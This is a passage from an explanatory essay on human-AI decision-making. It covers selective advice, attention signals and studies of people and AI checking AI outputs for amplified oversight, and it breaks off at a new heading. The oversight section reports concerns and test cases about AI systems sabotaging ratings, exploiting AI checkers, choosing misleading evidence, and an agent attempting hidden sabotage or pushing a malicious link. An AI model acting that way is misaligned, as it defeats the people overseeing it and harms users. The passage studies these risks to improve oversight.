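A standard conformal list starts with the most likely answer and works down, so it would never offer A and C without B. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni and colleagues use a model of the person's confusions to build better lists one answer at a time. Their method did better than conformal prediction in simulations. It needs data on which answers people confuse, and a list that omits the second most likely diagnosis might be hard to defend to a patient who turned out to have it.

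### Advice only when it is likely to help

An AI that advises on every case will sometimes mislead a person who was already right. Noti and Chen therefore added a second model that controls whether the person sees the advice. They trained it on 6,250 earlier estimates of defendants' risk to learn when the algorithm tends to be closer to the outcome than the person. It uses the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's first estimate, and shows the algorithm's estimate only if it predicts an improvement.

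In the test of the system, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants, always answering before any advice appeared. An estimate's error is its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. The linear score is 1 minus the error, and the quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error.

| When the advice appeared | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice copied exactly |
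|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Whenever it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

The last row requires knowing the outcome in advance, so it is a limit rather than a usable design. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic measure and 0.60 on the linear one, so participants with selective advice beat it only on the linear measure.

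The linear result is not good evidence of complementarity, because the linear score rewards exaggeration. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an estimate of 0% earns a better linear score on average than an estimate of 30%. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who answered 0% every time would have scored about 0.67, higher than any group in the table. The quadratic score rewards honest estimates, but someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.78 on it, the same as the group with selective advice. The experiment does show that selective advice worked better than constant advice for these participants, but not that they had become good at the task.

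People copied the advice more than twice as often when it was given selectively, probably in part because it appeared when their own estimate was poor. Noti and Chen also suspect a *scarcity effect*, in which people take advice more seriously when they see it less often. Among participants who received advice at random, those who got less of it did tend to follow it more.

Selective advice also preserved people's useful habit of rating some defendants' risk as zero. Participants without advice did this for about a tenth of defendants, and these estimates were more accurate than their average estimate. The algorithm never gave a zero, and people who saw its estimate every time almost stopped giving them.

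The main danger is that people will take silence as approval. The second model correctly chose whether to show the advice 74% of the time, so it sometimes withheld advice that would have helped. Compared with constant advice, selective advice cut the share of harmless defendants rated as high-risk from 38% to 23%, but it raised the share of risky defendants rated as low-risk from 42% to 51%. A court would have to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

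### Telling people what they or the AI have missed

If the person is included because they have information the AI lacks, the display should help them use it. Showing the AI's prediction can have the opposite effect. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. Without the AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. When the radiologists saw the AI's prediction, the pattern reversed.

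An obvious remedy is to remind people of what the AI can't see. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. Their 664 participants estimated house prices with help from a model that lacked some of the facts about each house. Reminders made people more likely to combine the model's estimate with their own judgement, but did not make them more accurate. (All groups beat the model, with or without reminders.)

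Making people with little experience of house prices more aware of the facts the model lacked during practice made their later estimates worse, unless they also saw continuing reminders of exactly which facts were missing. A general warning that the AI doesn't know everything may encourage novices to override it on a hunch.

*COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes ComplLLM, a language model that searches a text for facts that an existing recommendation has left out. In the paper's medical example, a vision model estimates from an X-ray whether a patient has a heart problem, and ComplLLM looks in the radiologist's report for findings that should change the estimate.

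They define the *complementary value* of a finding as

$$\text{best accuracy with recommendation and finding} \;-\; \text{best accuracy with recommendation alone}$$

Suppose the vision model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of illness, and 40 of them are ill. The best single guess for all of them is "healthy", which is right 60 times. If the reports mention excess fluid in 50 of the patients, of whom 35 are ill, then guessing "ill" for those 50 and "healthy" for the rest is right 35 + 45 = 80 times. The finding therefore raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. A finding already reflected in the model's risk estimate would add nothing, even if it predicts illness very well on its own.

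To train ComplLLM, Guo and colleagues first had a language model list the findings in past reports. They then estimated how the findings and the recommendation together predict the outcome, and rewarded ComplLLM for naming findings that improved on the recommendation. They gave no reward for a finding that wasn't in the text, and rewarded ComplLLM for naming none when no finding would help.

They tested the idea on people with a different task. They asked 232 online participants whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, and counted the majority view of a large and varied group of raters as the right answer. Everyone saw the verdict of one demographic group of raters as a recommendation, and each participant tried four kinds of help:

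| Help in addition to the recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Signals chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| A direct prediction from a trained model | 48.2% |
| Signals from ComplLLM | 60.9% |

The 11-point gain is large. Surprisingly, the direct predictions didn't help, even though the researchers estimated that they carried the most useful information. But 61% is a low score on a yes-or-no question, and people in the other conditions did no better than chance. The participants were also not professional moderators. They might have scored even higher by copying the direct predictions, so the experiment is evidence of augmentation only.

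A cardiologist and an internist who reviewed six patients' cases with Guo and colleagues found most of the medical signals relevant. They said clinicians already list supporting and contradicting evidence, and that the system could help them do this. In one case the system missed the patient's history of heart problems. It also discards rare findings, because it can't estimate their value from a handful of examples. It would therefore tend to leave out facts like Meehl's broken leg, which the person still has to look for.

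### Giving the answer or pointing to the problem

An AI can also flag that a decision is important without recommending anything. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues call this an *attention signal*, as opposed to an *action signal*, which tells the person what to do. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) compared the two in an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. At critical moments in a full game, players saw the best move, saw only a warning that the moment was critical, or got no help.

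Both signals improved play overall. The action signals helped more at the moment they appeared, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After attention signals, they thought harder and also played the following moves better. One participant admitted to having "got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating", according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*

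Laziness may be only part of the explanation, because a strong move can also lead to a position that the player doesn't understand. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), another chess study, argues that an AI should choose its advice by predicting what the user will do next. Suppose that one move wins with perfect play, but the player must find three difficult follow-up moves and has a 60% chance of finding each. The player will find all three about 22% of the time. A move that this player would go on to win with half the time is better advice, even though an engine would rank it lower.

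How well attention signals work depends on expertise. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Novices got less, probably because they were less able to find what the signal was alerting them to. Poulidis and colleagues give no figure for novices in their public account.

This is again augmentation, because a modern engine would beat any of these players. The study is more relevant to jobs where people must keep making decisions after the help stops. Chess also makes attention signals look more useful than they would be in many other settings, because an engine is very good at recognising critical moments. In a hospital, staff would soon stop paying attention to alerts that were often wrong, and a missing alert might lead them to relax at the wrong time.

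INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* reports on a study in which the people who gained from AI were those who knew when to rely on it, not simply the most skilled. One of the researchers says short training can help people match their confidence to their accuracy. Before redesigning the screen, it may therefore be worth training users to judge their own answers.

### Choosing a design

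The right design depends on what the user can do unaided and on which mistakes they make with the AI's help.

| User and problem | Design to try | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A capable person who follows the AI's mistakes | An answer before the advice, or evidence without a verdict | The person takes longer and rejects more good advice |
| A capable person who ignores good advice | Advice only when it is likely to help, or a few risk bands | Silence reassures wrongly, or a band hides a useful detail |
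| A person who can separate a few answers but not many | A shortlist | The right answer is not on it |
| A person who overlooks facts in long records | Signals chosen to add to the recommendation | Rare but decisive facts are missing |
| An expert who makes a series of linked decisions | Attention signals | Unflagged moments get too little care |
| A novice with a much better AI, or anyone with no time to think | A direct recommendation | The AI becomes the de facto decision-maker |

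Most of these designs have been tested in only one or two experiments, usually with online participants, so the table lists things to try rather than established rules. Most of the tests also predate current models, and a more accurate AI changes the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a forcing step makes people resist the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. With the 80% AI and the 70% person from before, the step lowers accuracy by one point. With a 95% AI and the same person, again making independent errors, it lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. In that case, only the AI is right in 285 cases per 1,000, and only the person is right in 35. A step that makes people equally sceptical of right and wrong answers therefore lowers accuracy more as the AI improves. A forcing step is worth keeping only if it makes people more sceptical of the wrong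 answers than of the right ones.

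## A worked case: people and AI checking AI outputs

AI developers also need people and AI to decide well together, because they have to judge what their models produce. In a common training method, people rate a model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training will reward both. Developers also use such judgements to test models and watch for harmful behaviour once they are in use.

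These judgements get harder as the outputs become longer and more complex. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach and expect supervision to become more difficult as a system's abilities pull further ahead of its overseer's. For sufficiently powerful systems they don't rely on human overseers alone, and want AI to help with the checking. This goal is called *amplified oversight*: with AI's help, people should still be able to oversee a system that is better than they are at the task. (The more common name is "scalable oversight", which can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.)

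Developers could also hand the checking entirely to a second AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, give several reasons not to. A model in training might learn to exploit an AI checker's weaknesses. An AI may be unable to work out what people would want in a completely new situation, and a capable enough AI might sabotage the ratings. Their study and two later ones, all with Rishub Jain as a lead researcher, measured whether people and AI together check better than either does alone.

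### Checking facts

Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to say whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority view counted as the right answer.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict among the properly formatted attempts, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that gave that verdict.

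The human checkers were 475 online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking, and each sentence got about 5.5 ratings from them. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%), and the AI 87.7%.

The researchers then applied a simple deferral rule. They kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62%, and otherwise used the human majority. That gave people 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%, so the combined accuracy was

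$$87.7\% + 0.146 \times (71.3\% - 60.5\%) \approx 89.3\%$$

The gain is about 30 more correct verdicts. At the workers' average pace of 25 ratings an hour, the 280 sentences would take about 60 hours of human work, or two hours per extra correct verdict. The actual time was probably higher, because difficult sentences take longer to rate.

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which inflates the result. But a range of other thresholds also beat the AI, and when they later collected new human ratings, the same threshold gave 90.3%. Nobody has yet tested the rule on new sentences.

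### Which help made people better checkers

The AI was less accurate than the people on these 280 sentences, so it was unclear whether it could help them. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
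|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but it also misled them most when the AI was wrong. Adding a confidence figure didn't prevent this over-reliance. Showing a verdict and a confidence figure without evidence also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone may have done so, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

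Quotations without a verdict were the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. The design resembles Miller's evaluative AI, except that the rater doesn't choose which possibilities to examine. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI's searches can find useful evidence even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion.

Two other displays seem to have made little difference. One showed only the search results, and the other was a simple debate that paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with one that it was not. Raters who saw the debate scored 64.9%, slightly below those without help. The debate had twice as much text as any other display, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate.

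In a further experiment, raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes.

### When help stopped helping

To measure how much the quotations helped the whole system, Jain and colleagues ran a larger round in which several people judged each sentence with the quotations shown. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and accuracy across all 1,918 rose to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

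A final round suggests that much of it did. Individually, raters without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1% in the first round. Some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and weaker raters may have dropped out. The table gives the whole system's accuracy when these raters handled the 280 sentences, with the threshold still at 62%.

| What practised raters saw | Combined accuracy |
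|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| All of that, plus the AI's confidence | 88.9% |

The quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and the fullest display cut individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tested its display on beginners and then kept it would have made its raters less accurate.

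All four arrangements still scored above the AI's 87.7%, so sending the uncertain sentences to people raised scores more dependably than any of the help did.

### A wider range of tasks

Oversight involves more than fact-checking. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They dropped one source because the AI, GPT-5-mini, got 98% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set their routing rules and tested the rules on the other 952.

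On the test questions, the AI scored 68.9%, the majority vote of three online workers scored 49.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%. The rule's 0.4-point gain over the AI is about four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain is no evidence of complementarity. The opportunity, the share of questions that only the people got right, was 8.9%, so a rule that always picked the right party would have scored 77.8%.

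The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Problems with the reference answers may partly explain this. In one set, an AI agent did an ordinary office task while attempting hidden sabotage, and raters had to say whether it behaved suspiciously. Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript as deceptive only if the sabotage succeeded, so their scoring could penalise a rater who spotted a failed attempt. Because 71 of the 106 transcripts carried the deceptive label, answering "suspicious" every time would have scored 67% on the full set, whereas on the test portion the AI scored 58% and the people 42%.

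The study also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker here than in the fact-checking study, because accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI got wrong.

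The second kind of help was *subtask delegation*. The AI broke each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to a person and assembled a final answer. On questions that require several separate facts, majority-vote accuracy rose from 45% to 55%. But the method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

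### The largest test

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues published a third study. It used 3,957 items from eight datasets and 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. The tasks included deciding whether an AI had lied, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%, and votes among three unaided people scored 62.5%. The oracle ceiling was 78.0%.

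Lucky guesses account for only some of that room. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. The ceiling on the test items was also higher for Sonnet paired with people (79.1%) than for Sonnet paired with a second AI model, Gemini 3 Flash (74.9%).

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help adapted from the earlier work. In one, Sonnet gave up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about.

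| Human votes | All items | Change where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

People with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity shrank from 12.7% of items to about 7%. Overall accuracy barely changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have seen little wrong.

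These comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the drop. The two kinds of help also came from different models, so any difference between them could come from the method or the model.

The raters' choices suggest how the AI's help could mislead. On the lie-detection items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, only 11% of the raters who picked from the list chose the right one. In the cultural-knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. In one conversation, for example, an AI assistant gave a user a health statistic that assumed the user was male, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised this as deceptive, but only one of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates did.

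Routing achieved little of the possible gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human group. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two parties.

That comparison is demanding because nobody knows in advance which party will do better on a given dataset. Across all test items combined, the rule of following whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unaided people, scored 67.9%, against 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The gain was less than a tenth of what perfect selection would have added.

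### Why fact-checking was different

The main difference between the studies is whether people were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low. In the fact-checking study, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was least sure. On the least confident test questions in Xu and colleagues' study, the human majority scored 35.2% and the AI 37.7%. Those questions were hard for both people and the AI, so sending them to people would not have improved accuracy.

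In the third study, whether people or Sonnet was right more often when they disagreed depended on the task. On cultural-knowledge questions where Sonnet's five attempts varied noticeably, people were right in 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 17. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right in 17 and people in 11. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, people were right and all five of Sonnet's attempts were wrong, so a rule based on Sonnet's confidence gave no warning and kept its answer.

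Shi and colleagues tried routing by the kind of question. A language model read each question and applied written rules about where people had done well in Xu and colleagues' study. The rules didn't carry over to the new tasks. Average accuracy was about a point below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance.

Fact-checking also suits people without specialist knowledge, because they can look things up. In Xu and colleagues' study, adding unaided people helped most on a set of web-search questions, where the gain was 1.6 points. Shi and colleagues used 240 questions from the same source, and adding individual raters to Sonnet raised accuracy from 81.2% to 85.8% under the best of three rules. But Gemini alone scored 89.2% on those questions, and adding people to it made almost no difference. Switching from Sonnet to Gemini would therefore have raised accuracy on these questions more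 than adding people to Sonnet did.

The form of help also differed. Both later studies showed people possible answers, and neither tried showing evidence alone. That design's success in the first study is therefore still a single result, but the later failures don't contradict it. The assistants in the third study also had no web search, even on factual questions where the AI used for comparison could search. On the web-search questions, Sonnet's candidates cut the accuracy of the human votes by 26 points. This is weak evidence about what a well-equipped assistant could do.

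### Checking an AI far beyond its checkers

None of the three studies involved an AI far more capable than every available checker. In the first, the AI scored only about seven points higher than the human majority, and trained people could still supply the right answers. Jain and colleagues expect supplying those answers to get harder. Once experts can no longer judge which answer is right, researchers will have no reliable way to measure whether a new form of help works.

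The gap in Xu and colleagues' study was wider, at 19 points, but it was between online workers and a small model. Specialists might have done much better on the science questions. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a test model scored below 70%. They rejected two others, including one on spotting backdoors hidden in code, because AI already scored about 96%. The large opportunity they report therefore applies to tasks that are difficult for current AI. They say their experiments don't establish how complementarity will behave with superhuman systems.

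The helpers in these studies also had no instructions to mislead anyone. Jain and colleagues' software ensured that every quotation appeared in the search results, but the AI chose which ones to show. A deceptive AI could choose genuine quotations that made a false sentence look true. Shah and colleagues worry about this kind of system, which confidently gives answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny. Developers could not rely on evidence-only help for oversight until it had been tested with such a helper.

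Shi and colleagues propose that AI should produce evidence, tests or smaller tasks that people can check even when they couldn't have found the answer themselves. This is easiest where checking is much simpler than solving. For example, a person who couldn't have written a program may still be able to see that it fails a test. The equivalent is less clear for a long strategic plan, or for a conversation in which the AI deceives by leaving things out.

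## How a wide expertise gap turns advice into the decision

When an AI is much better at a task than the person with the final say, the arrangement can fail in two opposite ways. In *harmful overriding*, the person keeps trusting their own judgement and rejects so much good advice that the pair does worse than the AI alone. In *rubber-stamping*, the person approves whatever the AI recommends, so the pair is exactly as accurate as the AI alone.

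The remedies conflict because urging people to be sceptical makes harmful overriding worse, while urging them to trust the AI encourages rubber-stamping. Final accuracy doesn't always show which problem a pair has, since a pair that is as accurate as the AI alone may be rubber-stamping or may be making useful and harmful overrides in equal numbers.

### How good the person's judgement has to be

Take again the 1,000 cases with a 70% person, an 80% AI and independent errors, where only the person is right on 140 cases and only the AI on 240. Let $s_R$ be the share of the 140 cases in which the person stands by their right answer, and $s_W$ the share of the 240 in which they stand by their wrong one. Their useful overrides outnumber their harmful ones if

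$$140\, s_R > 240\, s_W, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{s_R}{s_W} > \frac{240}{140} \approx 1.7$$

So the person must be at least 1.7 times as likely to stand by a right answer as by a wrong one. For an AI with accuracy $a$ and a person with accuracy $h$, the requirement is

$$\frac{s_R}{s_W} > \frac{(1-h)\,a}{h\,(1-a)} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{h/(1-h)}$$

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. The AI's accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the person's 70% means odds of about 2.3 to 1, so the ratio is again about 1.7. The table keeps the person's accuracy at 70% and raises the AI's.

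| AI's accuracy | Only person right | Only AI right | Ratio needed | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 140 | 240 | 1.7 | 14 points |
| 95% | 35 | 285 | 8.1 | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 7 | 297 | 42 | 0.7 points |

Raising the AI's accuracy from 95% to 99% raises its odds of being right from 19:1 to 99:1, so the person's judgement has to become about five times as discriminating. When the two disagree, the person is right about 2% of the time with the 99% AI, compared with 37% with the 80% AI. To beat the 99% AI, a person who stood by all seven of their right answers in those disagreements could stand by at most six of their 297 wrong ones. A hunch is too weak to overcome those odds, though evidence as strong as Meehl's broken leg can.

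Suppose that the person's judgement stays the same as the AI improves, and that when the AI disagrees with them, they stand by 60% of their right answers and 30% of their wrong ones. That ratio of 2 is just enough to beat the 80% AI, with a final accuracy of 81%. With the 95% AI they reach 89%, and with the 99% AI they reach 91%, eight points below the AI alone. They would do better by copying either of the stronger AIs every time, so a person who cares about accuracy and gets honest feedback will learn to do that.

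Overlapping errors raise the ratio needed against the 80% AI from 1.7 to about 2.5 at the correlation Shi and colleagues measured.

The calculation could also be too pessimistic where checking is much easier than solving. A lawyer can look up a case cited in an AI's brief and find that it doesn't exist, so someone who is often wrong when working alone can still be very good at telling real citations from fake ones. The ratio has to come from observing people as they work with the AI, because it can't be inferred from their unaided accuracy.

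### Which failure the clinical studies found

Campagner and colleagues use *human correction* to mean that siding with the person against the AI helps more often than it hurts, and *algorithmic correction* to mean that siding with the AI against the person helps more often than it hurts. If a pair always keeps the answer when the person and the AI agree, it outperforms both of them if and only if both conditions hold.

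People sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. If this does more harm than good, the person's corrections of the AI and the AI's corrections of the person must each make up for the loss. In the study of spinal X-rays, the orthopaedists abandoned 16 shared answers that were right and 10 that were wrong, a net loss of six. They kept a right answer against the AI 45 times and a wrong one nine times, a margin of 36. Switching to the AI's answer helped 38 times and hurt five times, a margin of 33. Both margins were far larger than six, so the pair still beat both parties.

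In the four clinical studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, clinicians using the AI did not outperform the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI weakens people's efforts to correct it. They warn that users who rely on the AI too much have fewer opportunities to catch its errors. This warning describes rubber-stamping, which does not match their own counts.

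| Study | AI's lead | Kept a right answer against the AI | Kept a wrong answer against the AI | Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Ratio reached | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 4 points | 202 | 238 | 21 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 11 points | 71 | 102 | 12 | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Bleeding risk, from bowel videos | 10 points | 410 | 649 | 75 | 1.34 | 2.11 |
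| Small-bowel inflammation | 3 points | 336 | 350 | 61 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

(The last two columns follow from the published counts.)

The four failures are mainly cases of harmful overriding. When the AI was right and these clinicians were wrong, they kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time. The AI rarely misled them, since they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Even if it had never misled anyone, only the small-bowel pair would have done better than the AI alone, and the other three would still have done worse.

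The clinicians also corrected a stronger AI no less often than a weaker one. In the three successful studies, where people were slightly more accurate than the AI, they stood by their right answers 64%, 78% and 90% of the time, no more often than in the failed studies. In the successful study on ulcerative colitis, the doctors rejected the AI's correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. Doctors using the AI still outperformed both the AI and doctors working alone, because people who are already more accurate than the AI can reject much of its correct advice and still do well.

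These studies can't rule out rubber-stamping elsewhere. The clinicians always answered first, and people tend to become attached to answers they have already given. The AI in all four failures was simulated and led by 11 points at most, and nobody had years of experience working with it. Rubber-stamping may develop with longer use, since the radiologists that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed rejected fewer of the AI's findings over time. A dominance trap may well exist, but finding it would require studies where the AI's lead is larger and people have had time to get used to the AI.

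### Counting the same evidence twice

Harmful overriding doesn't require stubbornness. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how a careful person who knows exactly how reliable the AI is can still use it badly. They split the benefit of AI advice into two parts:

$$\text{gain over the person alone} = \text{value of the AI's new information} - \text{penalty for misusing it}$$

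The value of advice is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from it on top of what the person already knows. This can be very different from the AI's accuracy. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Considered on its own, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to justify most treatments. If both flag the same person on independent evidence, the chance is 83%. But if the AI only reread the scan the doctor had already read, its agreement adds very little.

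Amin and colleagues study a misuse called *correlation neglect*, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent of their own view although both rest partly on the same evidence. The effect depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

In a small example, a doctor estimates a quantity by averaging four equally informative tests, and an AI does the same with its own set of tests. The doctor then combines the two estimates, weighting each by the number of tests behind it, which counts any shared test twice. The figures are average squared errors, with the error from a single test set at 1.

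| | AI saw 1 test, shared | AI saw 3 tests, 1 shared | AI saw 9 tests, 3 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| AI alone | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Doctor with the AI, double-counting | 0.280 | 0.184 | 0.112 |
| Best possible use of all the tests | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.100 |

In the first column, the AI has no new evidence, and listening to it makes the doctor's decisions worse. In the second, most of its evidence is new, and the pair beats both parties despite the doctor's double-counting. In the third, the overlap is still one third, but the AI has so much evidence that double-counting harms the decision slightly more than the doctor's one private test improves it. It is therefore better to ignore the doctor, even though that test gives the doctor information the AI lacks.

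Amin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps the person. If it is above one half, a weak AI makes the person do worse, and only a strong enough one helps. With still more overlap, the pair is never the best choice, and the organisation should rely on whichever party is better alone. For any positive overlap, a precise enough AI does better alone than with the person. They conclude that automation will eventually be the better choice if AI keeps improving and people's use of it doesn't. This is because people misuse the advice, since a person who used it perfectly would always add something.

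That conclusion assumes that the AI can keep gaining precision. In the model, the AI has a limited amount of evidence, and it may use all of it before it becomes precise enough that including the person makes decisions worse. If the doctor in the example had five private tests instead of one, the pair's error would be 0.080 even with double-counting, well below the AI's 0.111. Automation therefore comes soonest in work where the person and the AI look at the same material, such as reading an image, and it may never come where the person knows many facts that nobody records.

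The model also leaves out the opposite mistake of giving the AI too little weight. A person who makes both mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists did, could give the AI too much or too little weight overall. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know, which directly reduces the overlap.

### Why a reviewer stops checking

The person in that model puts the same effort into every case, no matter how good the AI is. Economists have long had an explanation for why real reviewers might not.

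In companies, the person with the right to decide is often not the one whose choice prevails. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. In their model, a subordinate investigates possible projects and recommends one. The superior can investigate too, which takes time, and can always overrule the subordinate. A superior who has learned the facts picks the project they prefer, but one who hasn't will approve the recommendation because choosing blindly would probably be worse.

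Suppose a manager has time to learn the facts about one decision in ten, and the subordinate finds a worthwhile project nine times in ten. The manager's judgement settles 10% of the decisions and the subordinate's settles 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act. The manager has lost no rights and has behaved sensibly. Overload and urgency shift more real authority to the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they don't get involved until it is finished.

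Someone who signs off on an AI's recommendations is in much the same position as the manager. When the expertise gap is wide, learning the facts of a case takes longer than the job allows, or is impossible, so it is rational to approve the recommendation. In the economic model, approval is rational only because the subordinate's aims are close enough to the superior's. A reviewer who can't judge an AI's answers will also struggle to judge whether its aims are close to their own.

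Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model to a firm with an employee and an AI. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability $E$. The employee chooses how hard to work, and more effort gives them a better chance of finding out for themselves which option is best. Let $\beta$ be the value the employee gets from the AI's choice, as a share of what they would get from their own. In the simplest version of the model, the employee's chance of working out the answer is

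$$1 - \beta E \;\text{ if the employee decides,} \qquad 1 - E \;\text{ if the AI decides}$$

Effort falls as the AI improves in both cases, because the employee's work becomes less likely to matter. Giving the employee the final say increases effort only if they dislike the AI's choices. With $\beta = 0.8$ and an AI that succeeds 90% of the time, the employee works out the answer in 28% of cases if they have the final say and in 10% if they don't. With $\beta = 1$, the figure is 10% either way. A doctor and a diagnostic AI share the goal of a correct diagnosis, so $\beta$ is probably close to 1, and requiring the doctor to make the final decision would do little to keep them checking.

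Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a worse AI than the best one available. In the simplest version of their model, if the employee and the firm want the same thing, the firm gets 100% of the possible value with no AI, 75% with an AI that succeeds half the time and 91% with one that succeeds 90% of the time. The firm could deliberately use an unreliable AI to keep people working, or an "antagonistic" one that favours options the employee dislikes.

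This advice assumes that an employee without an AI works hard enough to find the right answer every time, so the AI only creates a temptation to slack. That assumption is false when the expertise gap is wide. If a hard-working person can be right at most 70% of the time, weakening a 99% accurate AI to make them more attentive would lose far more accuracy than their attention could recover. Athey and colleagues themselves say that a firm should give decisions to a sufficiently good AI outright.

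### The recruiters who were not asleep

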